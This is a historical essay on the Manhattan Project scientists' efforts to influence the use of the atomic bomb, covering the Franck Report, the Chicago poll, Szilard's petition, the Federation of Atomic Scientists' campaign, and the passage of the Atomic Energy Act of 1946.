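Other changes had no technical purpose that Wellerstein could find. The censor cut the sentence about the "fateful importance" of how the United States revealed the bomb, and the final plea to treat its use as a matter of long-range national policy. The committee had written that the decision should not be left to "military tacticians alone", and the censor changed the phrase to refer to considerations of military tactics. He also blotted out one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only in 2014,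 from an original in the National Archives. In it, the committee feared that early unannounced use of the bomb might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite certain of the word "nascent".

The Bulletin printed the censored version on 1 May 1946, so the report's first public readers did not see some of its main political sentences. *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power* (2016), also in the Bulletin, calls the report the seminal document on nuclear arms control. That reputation comes from its publication, which came after the decision the report was meant to influence.

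### Szilard and Byrnes

Szilard met Byrnes at the end of May, before joining Franck's committee. Urey and Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the Chicago laboratory, came along. Szilard tried to talk about an international agreement. Byers reports that, by Szilard's account, Byrnes hoped to make the Russians more manageable and was also concerned about their takeover of Poland, Romania and Hungary. On the way out, Szilard said the world would be better off if Byrnes had been born in Hungary and become a physicist, and Szilard had been born in the United States and become Secretary of State.

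Only Szilard's account of this conversation is well known, and he gave it long afterwards, but it fits with the motion Byrnes put to the Interim Committee on 1 June. Szilard had raised the right subject with the right man a few days before the committee decided, but had failed to persuade him.

### The Chicago poll

In July Compton asked Farrington Daniels, who then ran the Chicago laboratory, to find out what its scientists thought. According to *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945), he took the questions by hand to eight section chiefs, who showed them to members of their groups. Each voter put the number of their preferred option in an envelope, and all voting took place on one afternoon. Daniels left out the Argonne laboratory and the patent division, and about two-thirds of the remaining academic staff voted.

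| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in bringing prompt surrender at the lowest cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
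| Withhold military use, but demonstrate the bomb publicly | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The date of the poll is uncertain. The published text of the memorandum gives "Thursday, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday. Ptak (2008) places the poll before the New Mexico test of 16 July, which would make Thursday, 12 July, the likely date.

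People soon disagreed about how to read the results. Nichols, then the colonel heading the Manhattan District, added the first two rows and concluded that 61 percent favored using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, U.S. News and World Report added the second and third rows and found that 72 percent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender before the United States used the bomb in combat. Howard Gest, a chemist at Oak Ridge during the war, calls Nichols's account inaccurate. The two percentages in Nichols's letter match Daniels's count, but the letter omits how the other 39 percent voted.

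The disagreement is over what the most popular option meant, because nobody defined a "military demonstration in Japan". One voter may have imagined a bomb over an empty bay and another a bomb on a naval base. If the phrase included bombing a city with a military headquarters, then Hiroshima roughly qualified, although the Nagasaki bomb followed three days later. The option also called for a new chance to surrender before full use, which is clearer and counts against Nichols. Only 15 percent chose to use the bomb in whatever way was most militarily effective, which is closest to what the government did. Only 13 percent wanted to rule out military use in the war altogether.

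### The petition

Szilard began with a position that few of his colleagues held. In the 3 July version of *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945), he asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war. He compared American bombing of Japanese cities with the German bombing of England, which the American public had condemned. Fifty-nine people at Chicago signed this version, but Szilard never submitted it.

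Szilard explained his purpose to colleagues at other sites in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He wrote that Truman would probably base his decision about the bomb on expediency, and that a short petition could not settle questions of expediency. He thought the petition had little chance of influencing events, but he wanted a large number of scientists to go "clearly and unmistakably on record" with a moral objection. He pointed out that many Americans blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against their government's acts, even though protest could have cost them their lives. Scientists in the Project, he argued, risked only the displeasure of their superiors.

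Szilard may have underestimated the displeasure. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* records that Groves wrote to a British official the same day, seeking facts about Szilard's reliability on security. Groves got nothing he could use.

Szilard softened the text to win more support. In the final version, dated 17 July, he asked that the United States not use the bomb unless it had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, he asked Truman to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Another group had signed a variant on 13 July with its own conditions, including a convincing warning and shared responsibility with the allies.

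Counts of the signatures on the final Chicago version differ:

- Szilard gave the number as 67 in August 1945, and Compton remembered him saying the same.
- An edition of Szilard's recollections counts 68 on the copy that the government returned to him in 1957.
- Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, has Szilard and 68 others, which makes 69.
- The transcription of *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945) lists 70 people by name, including Szilard.

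Seventy is the best count of signers, because anyone can check the names. The lower counts probably arose because people signed on many separate sheets. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* (2001), Gest found about 152 signers across three texts in the National Archives: 18 on the 13 July variant, 67 on the Chicago petition and at least 67 on a separate Oak Ridge statement, which he had signed himself. The Oak Ridge signers asked the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb's power before using it without restriction.

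Szilard and Nickson were the only members of Franck's seven-person committee among the seventy people who signed the July petition. Those who did not sign included Franck, Rabinowitch and Seaborg. Making the strategic argument in June evidently did not commit members to making the moral one in July.

The petition met resistance at the other sites. The physicist Eugene Wigner took a copy to Oak Ridge, where, by one account that Gest cites, the Army stopped its circulation and a colonel shouted at him. Someone there drafted a counter-petition, now in Szilard's file at the UC San Diego Library, which asked whether the men doing the fighting were not entitled to the weapons designed for them. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating Szilard's petition. As a result, there are no known signatures from the people who were building the bombs.

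Szilard wanted to send the petition straight to the White House. His colleagues pressed him to use official channels, and he reluctantly gave it to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Nichols, who sent it to Groves on 25 July. Groves's office delivered it to Stimson's on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe, and Harrison put it in a secret file. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

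Nichols had recommended forwarding the papers to the President "with the proper comments" because he thought this would make it easier to keep the scientists' political activity inside proper channels. He had a point, since people are more likely to use official channels if they can see that their views reach the people in charge. R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, recorded in May 1946 that the War Department had not sent the papers on because the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had already given their views through the Panel, and Truman was out of the country.

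When Szilard tried to publish the petition that August, the Manhattan District had it reclassified as secret and warned him that disclosure would breach his employment contract. An officer supposed that Groves did not want readers to think that dissension had slowed the work. In a letter of complaint to the University of Chicago's chancellor, Szilard wrote that the District's definition of "Secret" covered information that might injure the "prestige" of a government activity. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, also found two lists in the archive that divide the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many of them left the Project. He concludes that the Army used the lists for retaliation, which is plausible, but the lists alone do not prove it.

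### Channel, timing or content

The official channel may seem to blame for the failure of these appeals. Compton disagreed with Franck, yet he wrote the report's covering note and then helped to write the Panel's verdict. Groves controlled the route of Szilard's petition while looking for evidence against him. Szilard later mocked himself for going along with this in a satirical story, which Gest quotes. In it, Russian occupiers try him for war crimes, and the prosecutor has the petition struck from the record because Szilard should have known better than to hand it to his superiors.

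Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy and a member of the Interim Committee, had better access than any Chicago scientist and did not need to go through their channel. He had come to disagree with the committee's advice to attack without warning. He wrote a memorandum urging a warning and diplomatic efforts to get a surrender, and he obtained an interview with Truman. Bard told him that the Navy had already blockaded Japan, so an invasion would not be necessary. Truman assured Bard that he had considered the matter carefully, but the policy did not change.

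The timing was also bad. The Interim Committee had already made its recommendation, and Stimson summarized the committee's consensus for Truman on 6 June, according to Atomic Archive's *The Interim Committee Report*. The Franck Report was finished five days later. Szilard's petition left Chicago in the second half of July, when the Army was preparing the order to attack.

An earlier report might not have done better. Bohr had reached both Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 and persuaded neither. In March 1945 Groves discussed with the Under Secretary of War whether anyone was "flinching" from using the bomb. In a note that Byers quotes, Groves wrote that backing away would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. The two men agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race but not the need to go ahead. To object before officials were this committed,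 the Chicago scientists would have had to act before most of them had started to discuss the question.

The content of the Franck Report was probably the biggest obstacle. The report asked officials to risk a longer war for a better chance of Soviet trust. Byrnes did not think the United States needed Soviet trust, and Stimson believed that only a tremendous shock would make the Emperor surrender. The report offered these men no plan for ending the war. Szilard said in 1960 that a demonstration had not been the real issue, because he thought the United States should have negotiated. His petition came closer to a rival plan, since it asked the government to publish its terms, but he deliberately left out the practical arguments for doing so.

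A better channel might still have made a small difference. Clark Clifford, later an aide to Truman, wrote that nobody had presented the President with a full-scale argument for a demonstration, but that Truman told him he had considered the idea and decided it would not be enough. If Clifford remembered correctly, delivering the petition on time would probably not have prevented the bombing of Hiroshima, but it would have put the objection on record with Truman, which was most of what Szilard had hoped for.

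### Leaving the Project

Gronlund describes Rotblat as the only scientist to quit the Project on moral grounds, and says he left after Germany's defeat. But by Rotblat's own later account, he left at the end of 1944, when he learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and without that fear he saw no reason to stay.

Szilard reasoned from the same fact, writing in the petition that Germany's defeat had removed the danger of an atomic attack on the United States. He concluded that scientists should object, but not that they should stop work. Resigning is the more consistent response for someone who thinks the work itself has become wrong, but Rotblat's resignation had no visible effect on the Project, partly because secrecy hid his reason for leaving. He recalled agreeing to tell his colleagues that he was leaving for personal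 reasons, so they had no moral example to follow.

A larger group might have slowed the bomb by resigning, depending on where its members worked. By 1945 the Project could have spared many of the dissenters at Chicago, but not the physicists at Los Alamos.

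## The case for a public campaign, and how the Federation of Atomic Scientists ran one

After Hiroshima, scientists who disagreed with the government could talk to voters rather than only to the government, and by the end of 1945 many were doing so full time. In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a thesis on the scientists' movement, Drueding (2004) finds that most were young laboratory workers, not the men who had advised Stimson. Of the twenty-three delegates in the movement's Washington office that November, only six were thirty-five or older.

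Joseph Rush, a physicist who became the movement's secretary-treasurer, disliked the description of it as a "juvenile" uprising. In The Key Reporter (1947), Phi Beta Kappa's magazine, he pointed out that most people in the Project were young, and that section chiefs and laboratory directors had joined the movement too.

### Why they went public

Bohr, Franck and Szilard had already tried private advice and failed. Churchill had even called Bohr "very near the edge of mortal crimes" (quoted in Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). Many scientists also doubted that the Scientific Panel spoke for them. When Herbert Anderson read the May-Johnson bill in October, he wrote to a colleague at Los Alamos that his confidence in the Panel was shaken and that he believed "these worthy men were duped".

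This evidence that officials would not listen did not show that the public would, so the campaigners also made an argument about democracy. Harold Urey warned that if atomic weapons remained uncontrolled, citizens would know less and less about vital questions and would have to accept the decisions of "a few men in power". People already knew very little. Rush recalled that in the weeks after Hiroshima, Americans were hearing that Bing Crosby's brother had a defense against the bomb, that cars would run on atomic pills within five years, and that the country must keep the secret.

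The scientists thought they had a duty to correct this. Three of them, including Rabinowitch and Simpson, wrote in Life magazine in October 1945 that they had "the responsibility of warning and advising" mankind because they had helped it take its first step into a new world.

Rush summed up the warning as two facts and a conclusion. The American monopoly would be brief, and no effective military defense was in prospect, so the only hope of security was world control of atomic energy. The campaigners had reasons for each of the two facts:

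- **No lasting secret.** The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe compared what was public with what a bomb project needed, and estimated early in 1946 that any industrial nation could build a bomb in about six years. The Soviet Union took less than four.
- **No defense.** The physicist Louis Ridenour argued that no system would stop every attacker, and that with atomic bombs even a few failures would be intolerable. Edward Condon made the Franck Report's point about hidden bombs more vivid by suggesting a crate or a piano. When Congress asked Oppenheimer what instrument could find a bomb in a closed crate, he answered that it was a screwdriver.

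The conclusion was a political judgment, and Rush defended it in more modest terms than the slogans did. He did not think controlling atomic energy would end war, and he conceded that any agreement was very unlikely. But he thought it was the best place to start, because it would remove a grave provocation and the issue was not yet entangled in older disputes.

### From four associations to a Federation

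At first the scientists kept quiet, because the War Department had asked them for "the greatest possible reserve", but they did organize. The University of Chicago Library's *Guide to the Atomic Scientists of Chicago Records 1943-1955* (2007) dates the Metallurgical Laboratory's group, the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, to September 1945. Similar associations formed at Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York. According to Rush, about ninety percent of the research scientists in those laboratories were members. He had a reason to give a high figure, but it is believable, given how few people at Los Alamos had refused to sign the September statement.

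The scientists had been planning a national education program when the May-Johnson bill appeared. They pooled their money and sent two or three people from each site to Washington in relays, each staying as long as their vacation or leave lasted. By mid-October several were working out of the Wardman Park Hotel. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

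On 1 November, eight scientists from the four sites met in a Washington hotel room and founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists. They needed better coordination and a name that people would recognize. Under their declaration, the governing council would consist of whichever delegates were in Washington at the time. This suited a group whose lobbyists had to go back to work every week or two.

Scientists from the radar, rocket and biological warfare projects were also organizing, as were university staff. The American Institute of Physics' *Association of Cambridge Scientists records, 1945-1946* cover one such group, made up of Harvard and MIT scientists. In January 1946 the atomic scientists joined with these groups to form the Federation of American Scientists.

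The Federation was never large. Later that month its witness before a Senate committee claimed the support of more than 1,500 Manhattan Project scientists and engineers and thousands of other scientists. *Nuclear Protest Movements* puts its peak membership at about 3,000, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Our History* gives nearly 2,500 by 1948. To reach the public, the Federation needed organizations that already had members in every town.

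### Churches, unions and women's groups

Two weeks after its founding, the Federation met representatives of about sixty religious, farm, labor, racial and civic organizations and told them it had neither the money nor the experience to run a national information campaign. The meeting led to the National Committee on Atomic Information, which distributed material through its member organizations. Drueding counts only eleven groups when the committee was created, so most of the sixty probably joined later, if at all.

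The arrangement worked because the allies held their own events. Young people from the Congregational Church re-enacted the Senate's atomic energy hearings in front of three hundred delegates at a summer conference. The League of Women Voters put civilian and international control at the top of its two-year agenda. The National WWII Museum also lists among the scientists' supporters in the fight over legislation the General Federation of Women's Clubs, the Congress of Industrial Organizations (a union federation) and the Farm Bureau, which was harder for a senator to dismiss than a few hundred physicists.

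### Teaching senators and everyone else

The scientists' lobbying looked a lot like teaching. When a Senate committee under McMahon began to study atomic energy that autumn, they offered its members a course in basic nuclear science, which they called "physics for senators". They assumed that a senator who understood the subject could make good policy. But some in Washington told the scientists that they were not competent to discuss policy because they weren't senators.

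Alongside the briefings, the Federation asked supporters to send letters and telegrams. In July 1946, the scientists began telegraphing, calling and visiting the legislators who would settle the final text of the McMahon bill as soon as their names became public. The Washington office was still working this way in late May 1949, when the Federation of American Scientists reported about fifty telegrams in ten days, along with five memos and a radio broadcast with a friendly congressman.

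The campaign's publications reached many more people:

- The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which the Chicago group launched in December 1945 with Rabinowitch as editor, had a circulation of about 16,000 by the end of its first year. It was for scientists and lay readers, and always carried an editorial promoting the movement's aims.
- *Atomic Information*, the National Committee's newsletter for local groups, had a circulation of 10,000 by April 1946. It carried discussion guides, reading lists and cartoons.
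- *Education for Survival*, a folded leaflet, had sold 30,000 copies by June 1946. In it the National Committee explained how to run a community forum and how to approach radio stations, libraries and newspapers.
- *One World or None*, a paperback of essays published in March 1946 at a dollar, sold nearly 100,000 copies.

Katharine Way, a physicist at the Metallurgical Laboratory, edited *One World or None* with Dexter Masters of the publisher McGraw-Hill. Its contributors included Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and, more surprisingly, General Henry Arnold of the Army Air Forces. Arnold compared the cost of destroying a square mile of city with the cost of the damage, and concluded that air attack had become so cheap that no effort at international cooperation would be too great if it prevented an attack. Wigner explained chain reactions by comparing them with burning coal. In one of the last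 chapters, which discussed solutions, Szilard proposed that after a treaty the President should ask American scientists to report secret violations by their own government, once Congress had amended the Espionage Act to make that legal.

The National Committee also sponsored a short animated film called *One World or None*, which distributors carried in more than twenty cities from the autumn of 1946. In one sequence, rings of crosses spread across a map of Chicago to show the dead.

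The scientists had less luck with Hollywood. The actress Donna Reed had written to Edward Tompkins, her former high school science teacher, who now worked at Oak Ridge. Through her husband, a film agent, the Federation became a consultant on a studio film about the bomb, *The Beginning or the End*. The film took so many liberties with the facts that the Federation refused to endorse it.

### Einstein's Emergency Committee

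All this cost money. In the spring of 1946 Daniel Melcher, who ran the National Committee, thought the public would pay for a bigger campaign. Harold Oram, a New York fundraiser, estimated that a prominent scientist could bring in $20,000 a month. They went to Princeton to see Einstein, who became chairman of a new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. Bethe, Condon, Szilard and Urey were among its first members.

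In late May Einstein sent telegrams asking for contributions. They contained what became the campaign's best-known sentence, that the atom's power had changed everything "save our modes of thinking" and the world was therefore drifting toward "unparalleled catastrophe". The first appeal raised nearly $100,000.

Almost none of the Emergency Committee's money could go to the Federation, because the Committee was tax-exempt and could pay only for education, while the Federation lobbied Congress. The money went mainly to the Bulletin and the National Committee. The Federation spent about $23,400 in the first eight months of 1946 and was $10,000 in debt by September. Only last-minute gifts from its members kept it going. Its leaders considered applying for tax-exempt status, but the member associations objected that they would have to stop lobbying for particular laws and would have to balance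 every argument with its opposite. Instead, in December they set up a separate educational body, which was eligible for the Emergency Committee's money and received $13,600 from it.

So the movement's best-known members raised plenty of money to teach the public, but the people who talked to Congress relied on dues and small gifts.

### Did they frighten people too much?

The campaigners meant to alarm people. In *Education for Survival*, they urged readers to "make war obsolete before the atomic bomb makes man obsolete". Philip Morrison, a physicist who had walked through the ruins of Hiroshima, spent most of his chapter in *One World or None* imagining the same bomb exploding over New York.

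Some critics at the time thought the scientists knew too little about politics. Elmer Davis, a broadcaster who had headed the government's Office of War Information, reviewed the book under the title "No World, If Necessary". He found the authors convincing on their own subjects but accused them of a "terrifying unawareness of politics". Drueding replies that Davis was excluding scientists from politics because they were scientists, and that Davis had no solution either.

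She is partly right, but Davis had a point about how hard it is to get things done. In the book's final chapter, the Federation told readers that survival was at stake and then advised them to discuss the book with friends, ask for more literature and write to Congress. These steps might have seemed too small to anyone who had just read about the destruction of New York.

The historian Paul Boyer made a more serious criticism in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985). He argued that the scientists could not control what frightened people would want, and that the fear they helped spread prepared Americans to accept an arms build-up. Rabinowitch had come to a similar view by 1951, when he wrote in the Bulletin that scientists had tried to frighten people into being rational but had frightened many into blind hatred.

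It is hard to measure how much the scientists contributed to this, because Stalin's actions in Europe and the news of Soviet spies would have scared Americans anyway. But a reader who accepts that there is no defense and that the monopoly will soon end could reasonably conclude either that the world needs an international authority or that the United States needs more bombs while it is still ahead. Officials split in a similar way after the first test at Bikini, in July 1946. Drueding reports that the President's commission concluded from it that security required the elimination of war, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded that the country needed a large program of nuclear research and development.

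The Bikini tests also showed that frightening people has a practical weakness, because they compare what they see with what they expected. The first bomb immediately sank only two of the seventy-three ships in the target fleet, and newspapers suggested that the scientists had exaggerated. Later reports described worse damage, but fewer people noticed them.

The scientists had several replies. The first was that the danger was real. Morrison explained that he wrote about New York because Americans did not know Hiroshima's streets, and pictures of the damage there left them with only an abstract idea of it. This is a good reply, because an accurate description of what an atomic bomb does to a city will frighten people, and leaving it out would have misled them more. By 1951 the Federation's chairman, Lyle Borst, could also say that events had vindicated its warnings about monopoly and defense.

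The scientists could also say that they had done much more than frighten people. Drueding makes this case for them, citing the patient explanations in *One World or None* and the conferences that discussed the book. The choice to include Wigner's chapter also suggests that they wanted to do more than cause panic.

The Emergency Committee's own defense was weaker. It said that it did not propose to make policy, only to provide the understanding on which policy must rest. Yet one of its fundraising fliers listed six points "accepted by all atomic scientists". Drueding judges that only the first three were technical: bombs were cheap and growing more destructive, there was no defense, and there was no secret. The others included claims that preparing for atomic war would erode the social order and that the only solution was international control and an end to war. Not all atomic scientists accepted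 those, and Teller argued publicly that if international control proved unattainable, scientists had a duty to keep the country prepared for war as well as peace.

Arthur Compton had suggested a remedy in 1945, when he asked scientists to make clear that they were speaking as citizens whenever they discussed politics. He was not neutral, since he had complained privately that some of "our scientific boys" had confused matters by talking to congressmen. Smith (1965), in *A Peril and a Hope*, the standard history of the movement, considers his distinction hard to apply, but also sees that without one, the public could lose respect for science if scientists drew opposite political conclusions and called them all facts. The Emergency Committee would have lost very little by labeling the last three points on the flier as opinions.

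### Why the campaign shrank

The campaign did best when it had a bill in Congress to fight over. After Truman signed the McMahon bill in August 1946, the main remaining goal was international control, which Congress could not achieve by passing a bill. By March 1947 the scientists' groups had nearly given up on the United Nations talks. Members disagreed about what to do next. Some wanted world government at once, some wanted to be patient with the United Nations, and Urey considered a union of the nations willing to give up some sovereignty to defend themselves against totalitarian states.

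This ended the fundraising. In May 1948 Oram reported that the Emergency Committee still had at least 15,000 financial supporters but could not agree on what to tell them. Only eight of its twelve members had signed its latest statement. The committee stopped raising money that June, and the educational body it had funded shut down.

Fear of investigation also did damage. In July 1946 the National Committee dismissed Melcher, saying it needed a bigger name, but Drueding concludes from FBI records that the real reason was suspicion about his politics. Thirteen of his fourteen staff resigned.

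By early 1948 two people ran the Federation's Washington office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Newsletter* (1948) printed an account of a typical month:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Collecting information | 80 |
| Contacts with news services and publications | 40 |
| Correspondence | 30 |
| Memos and newsletters | 30 |
| Meetings and committees | 20 |
| Encouraging studies of social implications | 20 |
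| Speeches and conferences | 10 |
| Secrecy and clearance problems | 10 |
| Everything else, including looking for contributions | 20 to 40 |

The executive secretary wrote that officials in Washington often asked what scientists thought, but that usually nobody had put the issue to scientists in a form they could answer. He also thought the movement had to choose between living independently on its own resources and becoming an educational body that could accept large gifts, rather than keep trying to do both.

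The Federation stayed independent and became very poor. From mid-1948 it lived almost entirely on dues. The Federation of American Scientists' *F. A. S. Newsletter* (1951) gives a budget of $7,300 for that year, about a fifth of its 1946 spending rate. In May the council warned that the office might have to close over the summer for lack of $300, and members sent in about $600 within weeks. In June the Federation announced that it had given up its lease on a whole building and kept two upstairs rooms. It also admitted that it had made little effort to recruit anyone for a year and a half.

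That spring Borst wrote, "The world has not responded to our campaign of salvation," and said the Federation now had "no special voice" on most problems. In November the Federation of American Scientists published its council's explanation for the low membership and weak finances. The council said that no issue had captured scientists' imagination as those of 1945 and 1946 had, and that too few people were doing too much of the work. It also said that some scientists felt intimidated and were wary of joining any organization, and that many local leaders had moved to new jobs.

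The first reason needs some qualification, because the argument over the hydrogen bomb in early 1950 was dramatic enough. But Truman settled that question himself, and most of the debate before his decision was secret. In October 1945, by contrast, a scientist with a week's leave could take a train to Washington and argue against a bill before Congress voted on it.

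## Whether the scientists' campaign won civilian control: the Atomic Energy Act of 1946

Scientists from the project sites began taking trains to Washington in October 1945. Ten months later, Truman signed a law that gave the atomic program to a civilian commission. The scientists helped to defeat the War Department's bill, and Garisto more or less credits their lobbying with the law itself, writing that their "work paid off" when Truman dropped that bill. But Congress heavily rewrote the replacement bill in the spring and summer of 1946, and the final Act's secrecy provisions were far from what the scientists had wanted.

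### The War Department's bill in Congress

Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on 3 October 1945, the day Truman asked Congress to legislate. May chaired the House military affairs committee, and Johnson was a senior member of the Senate one. According to Wellerstein's *Liminal 1946* (2013), Groves and his colleagues assumed that Congress would largely accept their recommendations. This was not a foolish assumption, since they had just won a war with a weapon that hardly anyone in Congress had known about.

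It nearly worked in the House. May sent the bill to his own committee and planned a single day of hearings, on 9 October, with only supporters as witnesses. Patterson urged the members to act quickly. He argued that atomic energy was too big for any one government agency and that the War Department wanted to be relieved of responsibility for it, according to a Truman Library photograph caption (1945). Bush, Conant and Groves also testified.

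The short hearing turned out to be a mistake, because critics who had not yet agreed about the bill could agree that one day of friendly witnesses was too little. As late as 16 October, the Los Alamos physicist Willy Higinbotham wrote to the Chicago group that his colleagues were discussing the bill "for all we are worth" without reaching unanimity. After protests, May held a second day on 18 October, at which Szilard and Anderson attacked the bill. The printed record of both days, the House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic power. Atomic energy, hearings, 79th Congress, 1st session* (1945), is only 141 pages long.

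The protests had some effect on the text. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that May's House Military Affairs Committee, "flooded with scientists' protests", had begun to overhaul the bill. The committee then sent the full House a new version, H.R. 4566. Some members added minority views to the committee's report, *Atomic power. Atomic energy act of 1945* (1945). The House never passed either version, although the National WWII Museum describes the bill as having "sailed through the House".

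The Senate stopped the bill much sooner. The Congressional Record (1945) lists thirteen bills and a joint resolution that senators introduced on 3 October. All of them went straight to a committee except Johnson's, which the Senate ordered "to lie on the table". So the bill did not reach the Senate Military Affairs Committee, which would probably have been sympathetic.

Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican from Michigan, caused the delay. He wanted a special committee to handle atomic energy, and almost four weeks earlier he had moved to set up a joint committee of six senators and six representatives, as New Zealand's Evening Post reported in *Use of Atomic Energy* (1945). He seems to have been defending the Senate's right to study the subject properly. There is no sign that any scientist had asked him to, and most of the scientists had not yet read the bill.

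### How McMahon got the issue

Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, had also moved early, introducing a bill in the first week of September to put atomic energy under federal control and ban its private exploitation. The scientists did not yet have a national organization or a War Department bill to oppose. Wellerstein thinks McMahon saw atomic energy as a chance to gain public attention. He is probably right, but McMahon could still have been sincere.

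Vandenberg's proposal for a joint committee failed. On 22 October the Senate instead created its own Special Committee on Atomic Energy, with eleven members and McMahon as chairman. An American Institute of Physics catalogue entry lists the members, who included Vandenberg, the retired admiral Thomas Hart, and Johnson, whose bill the committee could now block. McMahon could set the agenda, but his colleagues might vote against him.

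He used the agenda well. The first printed volume of hearings covers five days of testimony between 27 November and 3 December, and Gosling writes that the committee met daily until 20 December. Groves testified on 28 November. The transcript (Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy, 1945) lists among those present Edward Condon, the committee's scientific adviser, and James Newman, a lawyer who was its special assistant. Condon was a critic of Groves and had denounced May's one-day hearing.

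Truman withdrew his support from the May-Johnson bill that autumn, by the end of November according to Garisto. The scientists' complaints about the Army were one possible reason. Another is that the bill would have reduced his own control over the bomb. Royall and Marbury, the War Department's lawyers, wanted experts to run atomic energy with as little political interference as possible. Commissioners would serve part-time and indefinitely, and the President would have only a limited power to remove them. Truman already had more control than that, because he commanded the Army, which then ran the program. He could have objected to losing some of that control even if he cared little about freedom of research.

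It is also unclear how carefully the administration examined the bill before Truman backed it. Gosling writes that the affected federal agencies approved it first, but the National WWII Museum reports surprise that neither the Bureau of the Budget nor any other agency had done so. The accounts may describe different stages of the bill, since the War Department circulated a draft in August. If the Budget Bureau had not cleared the final text, Truman had an easy excuse for changing his mind.

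McMahon introduced his new bill, S. 1717, on 20 December. It cut the commission from nine members to five and made them full-time. It also left out the War Department's exemption for serving officers. Groves objected to its weak security provisions, its low military presence and the full-time commissioners. He thought more eminent people would serve if the work was part-time.

He had a point about eminence. In July the Interim Committee had also preferred to pay commissioners by the day, because it thought salaries would expose the posts to political pressure. But part-time commissioners depend on whoever runs the office while they are away. Under the May-Johnson bill, a powerful administrator and a deputy would have run it, and both could have been military officers. Because the bill required the administrator to keep the deputy fully informed, some scientists guessed that the Army expected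 to fill one post and the Navy the other.

The July minutes give this suspicion some support. Groves had told the committee that the administrator should work under general rules set by the commission, without needing its approval for individual decisions. Any executive might want that freedom, but it was also close to how Groves had run the Manhattan Project, under a small committee that mostly did not interfere.

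In his *Letter to Senator McMahon* of 1 February 1946, Truman endorsed a civilian commission and asked Congress to pass a law "with utmost speed". The critics of the May-Johnson bill were now in a stronger position than they would ever be again. They had the support of the President and the chairman of the relevant committee, and a bill that, in Wellerstein's description, looked like something the scientists would have written.

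### The spy news and the spring amendments

On 16 February the press reported that Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, had defected and exposed a spy ring. The Canadian authorities arrested twenty-two people. Gouzenko had defected the previous September, so the story had been kept quiet for five months before someone let it out.

According to Wellerstein, Groves leaked the story. Groves was not very worried about the ring itself, because compartmentalization had kept the Canadians away from anything he considered important. But the story was very useful to anyone who wanted stricter secrecy. Wellerstein's essay cites no document for the leak, and the motive in particular is best read as Wellerstein's inference. The inference is reasonable, since Groves had just opposed McMahon's bill as weak on security.

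McMahon then called a closed session with Groves, Secretary of State Byrnes and J. Edgar Hoover, director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Groves told the senators that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the Project to Soviet agents.

The scientists had a good answer to the spy story. If the Soviet Union was already learning what it wanted, secrecy would not preserve the American monopoly for long, as they had been saying since the summer. But the senators drew the opposite lesson, and many of them had never accepted the scientists' premise. TIME's *All Over Again* reported that the Special Committee had argued for five months and agreed on only one point, that the United States should keep the secret, "even though scientists insisted there was no secret to guard." The physics lessons had evidently made less of an impression than the Federation hoped.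 The senators were still divided over whether soldiers or civilians should guard the secret.

The amendments that followed changed the bill in two main places.

**The military's role.** Vandenberg proposed a committee through which the armed services could advise the commission. His amendment originally covered anything the officers judged relevant to the common defense and security, which in an atomic program could be nearly everything. The scientists and their allies protested, and in April the senators settled on a narrower version that covered military applications. The committee became the Military Liaison Committee.

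The compromise still gave the armed services a good deal of influence. The Secretaries of War and the Navy would choose the committee's members and set their number. The commission would have to consult the committee on every matter that the committee itself considered related to military applications, including making and storing bombs and controlling information about them. The committee could not veto a decision, but it could appeal to the two Secretaries, and either of them could take the dispute to the President.

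**Information.** McMahon's original bill had a section called "Dissemination of Information". By the time the Senate voted, its title was "Control of Information" and it contained a new legal category, Restricted Data. In the final text, the U.S. Congress' *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the category takes in "all data" on three subjects:

- the manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of fissionable material, which is the uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction
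- the use of that material to produce power

Data stayed in the category until the Commission decided that publishing it would not harm the common defense and security. Ordinarily, an official looks at a document and classifies it. Under the new rule, a university physicist who worked out something about bomb design without using government papers would have produced Restricted Data before any official had looked at it. People later called such information "born secret".

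The clause's wording made some information inherently secret, though Congress may not have intended this. Wellerstein describes the clause as the last of several awkward attempts to avoid that result while still letting the Commission enforce secrecy.

In July 1945, Bush had proposed letting scientists publish unless there was a security reason not to. Congress reversed this rule for the three subjects it listed. On this point, the scientists' allies ended up with a stricter secrecy rule than the one Bush, an insider, had asked the War Department to accept.

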